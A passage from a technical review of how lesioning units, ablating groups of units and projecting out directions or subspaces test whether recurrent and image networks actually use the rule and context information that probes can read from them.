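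This result only seems to conflict with the 2022 result. One agent needed its "abstract" units and the other could lose its abstract-rule units with little harm, but the two studies use the word "abstract" differently. In the gate study, a unit is "abstract" if its gate is closed, and AlKhamissi and colleagues did not check whether a probe could read anything from it. No probe could have read the general principle of the task, that one object in each pair is always the good one, because a probe needs a variable with at least two values and this principle, unlike the match/non-match rule, never changes between trials.

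A rule-selective unit could have either kind of gate. If the 2022 agent retrieved the rule from memory when it saw the cue, its rule-selective units would count as "episodic" by the criterion of the 2021 gate study. The harm from deleting closed-gate units in that study is therefore not evidence for or against the 2022 claim.

The gate study suggests that a memory can store far more than an agent uses. The agent saves the cell state of every unit, but the closed gates then block much of it. AlKhamissi and colleagues estimate that saving only the values the agent retrieves could cut storage by up to 75% while keeping performance close to optimal.

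### A memory that the agent did not use

In the other precursor, an agent made no measurable use of its memory. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, trained it on Symbolic Alchemy, a game in which potions change the size, colour or shape of stones and so change their value. The potions' effects vary between episodes, so the agent has to experiment and remember the results. The agent had an LSTM with 256 units and a memory of up to 150 entries. Each entry recorded a stone's features before and after contact with a potion, the potion's colour and the reward. A transformer block, a network component that weighs stored items by their relevance to the current situation, condensed the entries and passed the result to the LSTM.

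In the standard version of the game, each of the 12 potions has its own slot, and the agent chooses a slot. In a modified version, the agent chooses a colour, and its input lists how many potions of each colour remain. The researchers trained agents on different combinations and then tested each agent with its memory working and with nothing saved in memory.

| Version of the game | Score with memory | Score with nothing saved |
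|---|---|---|
| Modified input and actions | 272.85 | 168.88 |
| Standard input, modified actions | 243.83 | 171.59 |
| Standard input and actions | 156.34 | 156.70 |

For comparison, a heuristic that plays largely at random scores 146.07, and an ideal observer, which reasons perfectly about the potions, scores 284.42. In the fully modified game, the agent lost about four-fifths of its advantage over the random heuristic when it could not save anything. With standard input and actions, its scores with and without saving differed by only 0.36, far less than the standard error of about 1.6.

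The memory entries had the same format in all three cases, so the third agent had the results of its experiments in memory but did not use them. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the changing contents of the slots. A slot might hold a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next, so the agent can't use what it has recorded about pink potions unless it also works out which slot holds one.

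Ritter and colleagues had a related problem when they fed the saved state to the network as an extra input instead of adding it to the cell state. Performance fell to chance, and they think the many additional inputs obscured the few that mattered. Whether an agent uses stored information seems to depend heavily on the form in which it receives the information.

The Alchemy result is only a limited parallel to the 2022 study, though, because the agent that ignored its memory played badly, scoring only about ten points more than the random heuristic. It had not learned to use the information, and nothing else compensated for that. It is more surprising when an agent performs well without depending on units that encode exactly what it needs to know.

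The Alchemy agent also had selective units, which the researchers recorded but did not lesion. Potions come in pairs with opposite effects, and the pairs are the same in every episode. Of the transformer's output units, 15.6% were positive for one potion colour and negative for its opposite, while no LSTM unit showed this pattern. Yet the agent often made useless moves that knowing the pairs would have prevented. For example, after seeing one potion make a small stone large, it might try the opposite potion on a stone that was already small. It made fewer such mistakes than the random heuristic, so it may have used the pairs somewhat. Only a lesion could show whether this advantage over the heuristic depended on the selective units.

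### Selectivity and lesion damage in image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had already found a weak link between selectivity and importance in image classifiers. They deleted units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. Their selectivity index has the same form as the one Wallis and colleagues used, but it compares a unit's response to its favourite class with its average response to the others. The parallel with a rule is loose, because these networks are feedforward and the variable is the class of the image, which the network has to output.

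In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which also detects units that carry a little information about many classes.

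One reason for the weak link is that the effect of a lesion depends on how active a unit is, but the index does not. In a hypothetical rule network, unit P's activity averages 0.02 under the match rule and 0 under the non-match rule, and unit Q's averages 2.2 and 1.8. By the monkey study's index, P scores −1, the most extreme value possible, and Q scores only −0.1. But if both units have the same output weight, the rule changes Q's contribution to the next unit 20 times as much as P's, because Q's activity changes by 0.4 and P's by 0.02. A researcher who deleted the units with the most extreme scores would remove P, see no effect, and leave Q, which conveys most of the rule.

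In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) deleted groups of units in four image networks and found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes pick out and the units whose loss does damage. A combination of selectivity and average activity predicted the damage better. They think linear probes are still somewhat useful because the units the probes pick out overlap with the important ones. For the match/non-match agent, these findings make it more plausible that less selective units carry the rule to the response. It would help to know the average activity of the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues deleted.

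Redundancy is the other common explanation for harmless lesions. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an earlier study in which deleting single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while deleting many units suggested that it was beneficial. Morcos and colleagues studied redundancy encouraged by dropout, a common training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. A network can withstand dropout by copying information into just enough other units. They trained networks with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30% to memorise randomly labelled digits. These networks lost little accuracy until the deleted fraction reached the dropout fraction, and then deteriorated quickly. Researchers would therefore learn little about such a network from a harmless lesion of 10% of its units, and they should report how the damage grows with lesion size.

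The value that replaces a deleted unit's activity also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activity did more damage than setting them to zero, so they used zero throughout. Mueller's objection to zeroing might suggest the opposite, that the average is the milder choice. The 2022 abstract does not specify the kind of lesion.

Deleting a unit can also damage performance on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, deleted a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Across the network's units, selectivity predicted the largest loss on any one class well but predicted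 the overall loss poorly. Deleting the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28% on average, while deleting random units made a negligible difference.

Less damage could go unnoticed in the match/non-match task. The two rules are equally common, so an overall loss of one point means a loss of at most two points under either rule, unless performance under the other rule improves. A larger loss could still go unnoticed in an uncommon type of trial. The first trial with new pictures is the obvious one to check, because the agent must apply the rule abstractly and can't rely on what it learned about particular pictures.

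Some recurrent networks do rely on a few specialised units. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes a language model in which two units store whether the subject is singular or plural across the words between the subject and the verb. Selectivity is a reasonable way to choose which units to lesion first, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them.

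### Units that matter only during training

Lesioning units after training can't show whether the network needed them to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes this point about single-unit lesions, because the network had the unit available throughout training. AlKhamissi and colleagues limited their conclusion to behaviour "at test time", so the rule-selective units may still have played a role during training.

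Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tested this possibility in a 50-layer image network. In the early and intermediate layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell quickly, though not to zero. Deleting the most selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, whereas deleting random units was about equally harmful throughout. This trend was clear in two of the three blocks of layers examined and weak in the third. Even in the early epochs, however, deleting random units did more damage than deleting selective ones.

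Their stronger evidence comes from training networks with a penalty that discouraged selectivity. Networks penalized from the start ended up significantly less accurate, but those penalized only from the fifth epoch onwards did about as well as networks without the penalty. The researchers infer that selective units help early learning and then remain as a vestige. They don't know how the units help, but one idea is that the network is close to linear at first, so later layers can use crude class information from earlier ones as a shortcut.

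The same experiment could be run on the match/non-match agent by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|d_j|,$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training objective, $N$ is the number of units, $d_j$ is the difference in unit $j$'s average activity between the two rules in standard deviations, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rule-selective units matter only for learning, the penalty should impair agents that have it from the start and spare agents that have it only later. The penalty would not necessarily remove the rule from the hidden state. A network could satisfy it by encoding the rule in combinations of units, none of which differs much between rules on its own, so an agent that learned normally under the penalty might still have relied on an encoded rule throughout.

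## Evidence from lesions of groups of units in multi-task networks

In a network that performs many tasks, deleting a group of units can destroy its ability to do one task without affecting the others. Researchers found this in a recurrent network of 256 units trained on 20 laboratory tasks at once. The tasks included moving towards a stimulus, moving away from it (the "Anti" tasks), choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and responding only when two successive stimuli match, or only when they don't. Each task had its own rule input, which stayed on throughout the trial.

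### Task variance and cluster lesions

To find groups of units, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus during each task. For unit $i$ and task $A$, the task variance is

$$TV_i(A) = \Big\langle \big[r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j',t)\rangle_{j'}\big]^2 \Big\rangle_{j,t},$$

where $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ under stimulus condition $j$, and the angle brackets are averages over the subscripts. The researchers turned off the network's internal noise for this measurement and left out the period before the stimulus. They divided each unit's 20 variances by the largest of them, then used a standard algorithm (k-means) to group units with similar profiles. This gave about 15 clusters.

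They then deleted one cluster at a time and retested the network on all the tasks. One cluster specialised in the Anti tasks. Two others specialised in decisions, one for each of the two modalities in which stimuli could appear (analogous to motion and colour).

The clearest result came from a pair of tasks in which both modalities are present and the rule determines which one counts. For each unit, the researchers compared the two task variances:

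$$\frac{TV_i(A) - TV_i(B)}{TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)}.$$

Most units fell into three groups: active mainly under one rule, active mainly under the other, or equally active under both. Deleting the group for the first rule left the network unable to perform the first task but still able to perform the others. Deleting the group for the second rule left it unable to perform the second task. This is a double dissociation, which the gate-based lesions of the memory agent did not produce. Deleting the shared group impaired every decision task.

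The connection weights explain the result. Each task's rule input strongly inhibits the other task's group, silencing it. Both groups feed the shared group, so the rule determines which modality affects the decision. An observer could read the rule from either group, and the network needs both groups. But each group also carries the evidence about its own modality, so deleting a group would make the network fail for lack of evidence even if it still had the rule.

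The 50% argument for the match/non-match task doesn't apply to these tasks, because a network can ignore the rule and still get about 75% of trials right. If it added the two modalities together, it would be right on the half of trials where they agree and on about half of the rest. Some networks did get stuck at this strategy during training. A lesion that lowers accuracy from 100% to 75% may therefore have removed all influence of the rule.

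### Why these lesions don't contradict the memory agent

Task variance does not measure rule selectivity, so these results may only seem to conflict with the claim of AlKhamissi and colleagues that a network can lose its rule-selective units with little harm. Two hypothetical units illustrate the difference.

| | Activity in task A (two stimuli) | Activity in task B (two stimuli) | Rule readable from average activity? | Task variance in A, B |
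|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit X | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | Yes | 0, 0 |
| Unit Y | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 | No | 0.09, 0 |

Unit X encodes the rule perfectly, but its task variance is zero in both tasks because it does not respond to the stimulus. Unit Y has the same average activity in both tasks, but its task variance classifies it as a specialist in task A. The researchers excluded units with very low total variance, which they note removes any unit selective only for the rule. Their lesions therefore show that the network's performance depends on units that process stimuli for a particular task, but not whether it depends on units like X, which are the most likely to count as abstract-rule units.

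Another limitation is that the rule input is always on, so the network never has to store the rule, and the input can restore the rule after a lesion.

Clusters also don't form in every network. The researchers trained 256 versions with different settings, and the function that turns a unit's drive into activity had the largest effect on the number of clusters. Over 80% of networks with functions that never level off at high drive had more than five clusters. With tanh and a similar function, about 80% had two, the fewest the clustering algorithm could return. In such networks, a computation may depend on a combination of many units, with no group of units corresponding to it. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem by deleting directions of activity, which need not line up with units.

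### Motifs shared between tasks

Some clusters in the 20-task network served several tasks. For example, one was active both when the network compared two stimuli shown together and when it had to remember one until the other appeared. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, describe this kind of reuse in terms of dynamical motifs, which are structures in how the hidden state changes over time, such as a set of stable states that can hold a memory. According to *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, they found that a network shares motifs both between tasks and between periods of the same task.

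To analyse motifs, researchers look for fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same while the input is constant. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* explains that this works well for multi-task networks because their inputs are constant within each period of a trial and change abruptly between periods, so each period has its own set of fixed points to compare with the others.

If several tasks rely on one motif, deleting the units that produce it should impair all of them. For instance, a lesion that destroyed the motif that stores the first picture would impair performance under the match and non-match rules alike.

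### A rule that the network has to infer

Some tasks provide no rule input. Liu and Wang (2024), in *Flexible gating between subspaces in a neural network model*, trained networks on a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a psychological test of mental flexibility. A reference card appears, followed by three test cards. One test card matches it in colour, one in shape and one in neither. The correct choice depends on whether the current rule is colour or shape. The rule changes without warning, so the network has to infer the change from an error.

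Each network has two modules of 100 units. One, which we call the rule module, receives feedback on the previous choice. The other, the sensorimotor module, receives the cards as input and outputs the choice. In each module, 70 units are excitatory and 30 are inhibitory. The inhibitory units come in three types, PV, SST and VIP, named after the classes of neuron in the brain that their connections are modeled on.

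After training, Liu and Wang found two main populations of excitatory units in the rule module. About 23% were rule neurons, which stay active from trial to trial while one rule is in force. Another 23% responded to the combination of an error and a rule. Suppose the network is following the colour rule and makes an error:

1. The error signal excites the error-and-rule units for both rules.
2. The active colour units excite the error units for shape and, through PV units, inhibit the error units for colour. The error units for shape therefore become more active.
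3. They excite the rule neurons for shape, which suppress those for colour. The network now follows the shape rule.

The rule signal then reaches the sensorimotor module by three routes. Excitatory rule neurons connect directly to excitatory units that prefer the same rule. They also excite PV units, which inhibit units that prefer the opposite rule. The third route runs through VIP and SST units, and the SST units inhibit the dendrites (input branches) of units that prefer the opposite rule. A sensorimotor unit may, for example, respond most strongly when the rule is colour and both the reference card and the card at location 1 are blue. That unit then drives the output for location 1.

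This account is based mainly on the connection weights, but Liu and Wang also tested parts of it. They cut the connections between the modules and let the networks run for five simulated seconds without input. Activity in the rule module died away in 42 of the 52 networks that switched rules quickly and in all 28 that switched slowly. Most of these networks therefore needed the sensorimotor module to keep the rule in memory, and damage to that module could erase the rule even if the rule neurons were intact.

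Silencing the SST units in the sensorimotor module reduced performance to chance and weakened the module's combined coding of rule and card. This supports the proposed route, but SST units inhibit dendrites throughout the module, so silencing them may disrupt more than the rule. The size of the drop could help distinguish loss of the rule alone from wider disruption. A network that had lost only the rule could still avoid the card that matches in neither feature and would score 50%, whereas choosing randomly among the three cards would give 33%.

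Silencing the VIP units in the trained network made no significant difference, even though the rule neurons connect more strongly to VIP units that prefer the same rule, as the third route requires. Liu and Wang explain that the SST units keep the VIP units largely inhibited, so silencing them removes little activity.

The main text reports no lesion of the rule neurons. Their existence is not surprising, because Liu and Wang trained the rule module to report the current rule and trained the network to choose the right card. The rule would be readable from the rule module even if the sensorimotor module tracked it in some other way.

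### Silencing units for part of a trial

Most lesions last for the whole trial, so they can show that a network needs the units but not when it needs them. In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025) silenced units in separate periods of a trial. They first recorded from mice that heard two tones, one second apart, and after another delay licked a spout if the tones were the same. In the medial prefrontal cortex, one cluster of neurons distinguished the tones while they were playing. Another, the memory cluster, held the identity of the first tone during the first delay and the coming choice during the second.

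Osako and colleagues then trained recurrent networks of 450 units to perform the task and to imitate these recordings. They assigned 312 units to imitate neurons in the stimulus cluster and 77 to imitate those in the memory cluster. These clusters therefore reflect the training target, whereas the clusters in the 20-task network emerged without such a target. The researchers silenced each cluster in five periods: before the first tone, during each tone and late in each delay.

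| Period | Silencing the stimulus cluster | Silencing the memory cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first tone | No impairment | No impairment |
| First tone | Impairs performance | No impairment |
| Late first delay | No impairment | Impairs performance |
| Second tone | Impairs performance | No impairment |
| Late second delay | No impairment | Impairs performance |

The stimulus cluster makes up 69% of the network's units, yet the network could still perform the task without them late in a delay, though not while a tone was playing. Cutting only the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster during the tones also impaired performance, which suggests that these connections carry the tone's identity. In mice, a less specific version of the experiment silenced excitatory neurons throughout the region. Accuracy fell in every period tested, as one would expect if different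 neurons in the region were needed at different times.

These networks always followed the match rule, so they had no changing rule to encode. But the method would suit a network that follows both rules. If a rule-selective unit matters only when the second picture arrives, silencing it at the end of the trial would make it look unused, and silencing it throughout would not show that its late activity has no effect.

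A short lesion can also fail to reveal that the network uses a unit, because the unit's activity may recover before the network needs it. In the 20-task network, one time step is 20 milliseconds and the units' time constant is 100 milliseconds, so each step closes a fifth of the gap between a unit's activity and the level set by its inputs. If those inputs are steady, a silenced unit regains $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$ of its activity within 100 milliseconds of release, and 89% within 200. A brief lesion early in a long delay could therefore do little harm. The researcher can rule this out by keeping the unit silent up to and during the moment when the network has to apply the rule.

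### When one lesion changes the effect of another

Deleting units one at a time can be misleading even when the timing is right, because the effect of one deletion may depend on which other units remain. Consider three units that all equal the rule, $R = +1$ for match and $R = -1$ for non-match, in a network that applies the rule given by the sign of

$$D = 3h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$$

and guesses if $D$ is zero. A probe can read the rule from any of the three units without error, although $h_3$ pushes the network towards the wrong rule. There are eight possible lesions, counting the one that deletes nothing.

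| Units deleted | $D$ on a match trial | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% |
| $h_1$ | −1 | 0% |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 100% |
| $h_3$ | 4 | 100% |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | −2 | 0% |
| $h_1$ and $h_3$ | 1 | 100% |
| $h_2$ and $h_3$ | 3 | 100% |
| All three | 0 | 50% |

Deleting $h_3$ as well as $h_1$ restores perfect performance, because $h_2$ can supply the rule once $h_3$ no longer opposes it. So $h_2$ is a backup for $h_1$, and losing $h_1$ is disastrous only when $h_3$ is intact. A researcher who deleted only one unit at a time would miss this and conclude that the network uses $h_1$ and ignores the other two units. Testing pairs would be enough to reveal the backup here, but in a larger network it might work only after the researcher had deleted several opposing units.

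In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) credit Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) with showing that a second lesion can undo the damage from a first, and cite that work as an earlier attempt to test every combination of lesions.

### Averaging over every lesion

Nam and colleagues test all the combinations too, but summarise the results as a probability distribution. Let a mask $m$ list which units the researcher keeps (1) and deletes (0). An ordinary lesion study measures $P(c \mid t, m)$, the probability that the network is correct ($c$) on task $t$ with that mask. Nam and colleagues reverse the question. If all masks were equally likely beforehand and the network succeeded, which mask was it probably wearing? Their answer is

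$$P(m \mid t, c) = \frac{O(m)}{\sum_{m'} O(m')}, \qquad O(m) = \frac{P(c \mid t, m)}{1 - P(c \mid t, m)}.$$

They weight each mask by its odds $O(m)$ instead of the accuracy that Bayes' rule would use, because accuracy separates good masks from bad ones too weakly. A mask with 95% accuracy gets 19 times the weight of one with 50% when odds are used, but would get only about twice the weight with accuracy.

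To find the importance of unit $i$, they add up the probabilities of all the masks that keep it. If the total is $p$, then

$$\text{importance}_i = 1 - H(m_i \mid t, c) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Importance is 0 when $p = 0.5$, meaning that success does not indicate whether the unit was present, and 1 when $p$ is 0 or 1. A unit that interferes with the task can therefore score as high as one that the task requires.

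In the three-unit example, suppose occasional slips limit accuracy to between 5% and 95%. Five masks then have odds of 19, two have odds of about 0.05, and the mask that deletes every unit has odds of 1. These odds give $p = 0.79$ for $h_1$, $0.59$ for $h_2$ and $0.40$ for $h_3$, and importances of 0.26, 0.03 and 0.03. The method correctly ranks $h_1$ highest, and $h_3$ has a $p$ below one half, which shows that it tends to interfere.

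The measure can also separate redundant units from irrelevant ones. In network A of the earlier two-unit example, where both units contribute, deleting $h_1$ alone does no harm, but the importance of $h_1$ is 0.07 (with the same limits on accuracy). In network B, which ignores $h_1$, its importance is exactly 0. But this difference shrinks quickly as redundancy grows. If any one of ten units is enough for the task, almost every mask succeeds and each unit's importance is below one in a million, so a researcher could easily mistake all ten for irrelevant units.

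Nam and colleagues applied the method to a feed-forward network that predicts the features of 350 animals. The network receives an animal and one of 36 tasks, which specifies the kind of feature to predict, such as the animal's category. They deleted units from the 24-unit layer that represents the task. Across ten trained copies of the network, a unit's importance correlated with its activity at 0.661, so activity accounts for about 44% of the variation in importance. Many units were highly active but had low importance.

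Those units might encode task information that the network doesn't use, but the result doesn't establish this. A unit that is equally active in all 36 tasks doesn't encode which one the network is performing. Other units might be redundant. Nam and colleagues found that interactions between units reduced the entropy of the masks by only 4.62%, which they take as a sign that the units work mostly independently. But ten fully interchangeable units would reduce it by only about 0.01%, so a low figure doesn't rule out heavy redundancy.

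The average also heavily weights badly damaged networks, since a typical mask deletes about half the units. A unit may score highly because it compensates for the other deleted units, even if deleting it alone has little effect.

Testing all $2^{24}$ masks (about 17 million) on the 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours of GPU time. Nam and colleagues also trained a second network to propose masks in proportion to their odds, which closely approximated the full result with about 1% of the computation. They haven't shown that the method works on recurrent networks, which have many more possible masks because units can be silenced at different times. Silencing each of 24 units separately in each of five periods would allow $2^{120}$ masks.

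## Evidence from removing directions and subspaces

Even testing every combination of lesions may fail to isolate a rule, because each unit can carry part of the rule and part of something else. As before, let $R$ stand for the rule ($+1$ for match) and $S$ for the comparison ($+1$ for identical pictures). Suppose a network has three units and the hidden state

$$h = R\,(2, 2, 1) + S\,(1, -2, 2).$$

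Deleting any one unit leaves the rule exactly recoverable from the other two. Without the first unit, for example, the others sum to $(2R - 2S) + (R + 2S) = 3R$. A researcher would have to delete all three units to erase every trace of the rule, which would also erase $S$.

The alternative is to remove a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the researcher subtracts whatever part of the hidden state lies along it:

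$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

This operation is a projection. In the example the rule lies along $(2, 2, 1)$, which has length 3, so $v = (\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. On a match trial with identical pictures, $h = (3, 0, 3)$ and $h \cdot v = 3$, so $h' = (3, 0, 3) - (2, 2, 1) = (1, -2, 2)$. On a non-match trial with identical pictures, $h = (-1, -4, 1)$ and $h \cdot v = -3$, so $h'$ is again $(1, -2, 2)$. The state no longer depends on the rule, but all three units are still active and $S$ is intact. To remove a subspace, researchers do the same for several directions at right angles to each other.

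### Which direction to remove

The example works neatly because the vectors for $R$ and $S$ are at right angles. When they aren't, the direction that best predicts the rule differs from the direction in which the rule moves the state. Consider two units with

$$h = R\,(1, 1) + S\,(1, 0).$$

The second unit equals $R$, so a regression puts all its weight on that unit and returns the direction $(0, 1)$. But switching the rule moves the state along $(1, 1)$. A researcher could remove the rule in at least three ways.

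| Removal | Remaining state | Rule | Same or different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the regression direction, $(0, 1)$ | $(R + S,\ 0)$ | Readable on 75% of trials | Readable on 75% of trials |
| Project out the difference between the rules' averages, $(1, 1)$ | $(0.5S,\ -0.5S)$ | Gone | Readable, but in a new place |
| Read $R$ along $(0, 1)$, then subtract $R\,(1, 1)$ | $(S,\ 0)$ | Gone | Unchanged |

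In the first row, the remaining unit is $2$ or $-2$ when $R$ and $S$ agree, and its sign identifies the rule. When they disagree, the unit is $0$ and the rule can only be guessed. Removing a direction that predicts the rule perfectly can therefore leave much of the information about the rule in place.

### A context direction that the network could lose

The context direction that Saha and colleagues deleted with little effect was a regression direction of this kind. They used a task that Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013 in a study of monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving coloured dots, and a context cue indicated whether to report the direction of motion (left or right) or the colour (red or green). The context acts as the rule because the same dots can require different responses depending on the context.

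The networks that Saha and colleagues trained receive three numbers instead of the dots and the cue: the strength of the motion, the strength of the colour, and a context signal of $+1$ for motion or $-1$ for colour. A trial lasts 50 time steps, and the motion and colour are present for the last 40. Their strengths range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, with added noise of standard deviation 1, so the network has to accumulate evidence. The ten networks each had 256 tanh units and were right on about 87% of the trials that have a correct answer. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging all 40 steps would give about 89%, so the networks were close to the best possible performance.

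The researchers then fitted four linear regressions to predict motion, colour, context and choice from the hidden state at the last stimulus step. The $R^2$ was above 0.999 for context, 0.77 for motion and 0.76 for colour. Each regression gives a direction, and the researchers projected directions out of the hidden state at every time step while the network ran. Removing any single direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The researchers describe the directions as "informationally relevant but not causally necessary".

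It would be a mistake to conclude that the network ignores the context. As in the two-modality tasks, a network without the context could be right only half the time when the two features conflict. Here the irrelevant feature takes one of seven values, independently of the relevant one. On average, three agree with the relevant feature, one is zero and three conflict, so the maximum accuracy is

$$\frac{3 + 1 + 1.5}{7} \approx 79\%.$$

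After the removal, the networks still scored nearly 87%, so the context must have continued to affect their responses.

The motion result supports the same interpretation. Removing the motion direction was just as harmless, even though a network with no information about motion would score 50% on motion trials. Information about motion could evidently reach the response by another route.

### How the context could survive the removal

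The context signal stays on for all 50 steps, so the network receives it again after every removal. It may not need to store the context at all, because a single update can combine the signal with the incoming evidence. The version of the task in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) makes this easy to calculate. It gives each context its own input, which is 1 when that context applies and 0 otherwise. Imagine a tanh unit whose drive is the motion strength plus twice the colour-context input:

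- In the motion context, motion of $\pm 0.5$ gives activity of $\tanh(\pm 0.5) = \pm 0.46$, a difference of 0.92.
- In the colour context, the drive is $2 \pm 0.5$, and the activity is 0.99 or 0.91, a difference of 0.08.

The unit responds about eleven times as strongly to motion when motion is relevant as when it is not. Erasing the context from the hidden state just beforehand would not prevent this, because the context enters with the next input. Erasing it again after that input would be too late, because the network would already have let the motion in or blocked most of it.

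Saha and colleagues fitted the direction at the last stimulus step but removed it at every step, so the removal may also miss context that the network encodes along a different direction earlier in the trial. If that direction were at 60° to the fitted one, removing the fitted direction would leave $\sin 60° \approx 87\%$ of the difference between the two contexts. A researcher can check for this by fitting a separate direction at each step.

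Even at the last step, removing the regression direction may leave the context readable, as in the first row of the two-unit table. Motion, colour and choice all affect the same units, so the regression direction tilts to cancel their effects. Training a new probe on the hidden states after the removal would show whether the context is still readable. If it is, the experiment has tested only one of several directions that carry the context.

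The experiment is stricter if the cue is shown only briefly. In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) trained networks of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, on a version in which the cue disappears before the motion and colour arrive. The networks therefore had to keep the context in the hidden state through a short delay.

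Langdon and Engel looked for a small circuit within the large network. They modelled the hidden state $y$ as $y = Qx$, where $x$ holds the activity of eight nodes (two each for context, motion, colour and choice) and $Q$ maps these nodes onto the network's 50 units. They fitted $Q$ together with $w_{rec}$, the matrix of connections between the nodes, so that the small circuit would reproduce both the network's activity and its choices. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in the activity on test data.

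In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant feature. A good fit does not prove that the network works this way, so Langdon and Engel tested the circuit's predictions by changing the network's own weights. Changing the circuit's connection from node $j$ to node $i$ corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^{\top}$ to the large weight matrix, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. These changes altered the network's behaviour as the small circuit predicted. These networks therefore used their context representation, which counts against any general claim that networks encode the context in this task without using it.

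They also found that methods based only on correlation with task variables are biased towards representations that don't affect behaviour. Regression is one such method, so this bias could explain why Saha and colleagues found a direction that predicts the context well but has little effect on behaviour, although their networks differed in size and cue timing and had no separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

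*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) shows that the effect of removing connections can also depend heavily on which ones are removed. The researchers rotated the recurrent weights of trained networks into a nearly triangular form (a Schur decomposition) and deleted blocks of them. They measured error as the fraction of variance in the correct output left unexplained, where 1 is no better than always giving the average output. In a context-dependent integration task, the error was initially about 0.01. Deleting one block raised it by 0.94, while deleting another had little effect.

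### Subspaces that the network needs

Saha and colleagues suspected that the network's use of motion and colour was spread over more than one direction each, so they had an optimiser look for larger subspaces. It learns a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to the one that Langdon and Engel fitted) that rewrites the hidden state as

$$Qh = [\,z_{\text{motion}},\ z_{\text{colour}},\ z_{\text{rest}}\,].$$

The researchers train $Q$ so that a linear readout can answer motion trials from $z_{\text{motion}}$ alone and colour trials from $z_{\text{colour}}$ alone. To test the result, they set one block to zero at every time step, convert back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue.

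They compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. An orthogonal matrix rotates the state, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to the others. A general invertible matrix also allows blocks at other angles, so it can remove one variable without disturbing another that overlaps with it, as in the last row of the two-unit table.

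They summarised each result with a double-dissociation index:

$$DDI = \max\big(\min(\Delta^{\text{sel}}_1, \Delta^{\text{sel}}_2) - \max(\Delta^{\text{col}}_1, \Delta^{\text{col}}_2),\ 0\big).$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the accuracy lost on the function that a removal should impair, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the accuracy lost on the other function. The index is the smaller of the two $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ values minus the larger of the two $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ values.

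For permutations and rotations, the index was near zero at every subspace size from 2 to 50 dimensions. For general matrices, it rose until the subspaces had about 15 to 20 dimensions and then levelled off. It averaged 0.277 at 15 dimensions. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy by about 39% on motion trials but by less than 4% on colour trials, and removing the colour subspace had the opposite effect.

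| Removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything outside the two subspaces | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6 points, so the index is $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. Removing the motion subspace left the network nearly guessing on motion trials, whereas removing the single motion direction made almost no difference.

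A matrix with 256 rows and columns is so flexible that the optimiser might have produced a dissociation in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this with two controls. For each learned matrix, they tried 100 random ones that stretch the state by the same amounts but in random directions. The average index was 0.0009 for the random matrices and 0.261 for the learned matrices in the same comparison. They also refitted the matrices after shuffling the motion and colour answers among trials, which gave an index of 0.010. No control matrix matched the learned one for its network, so the dissociation reflects something in the networks.

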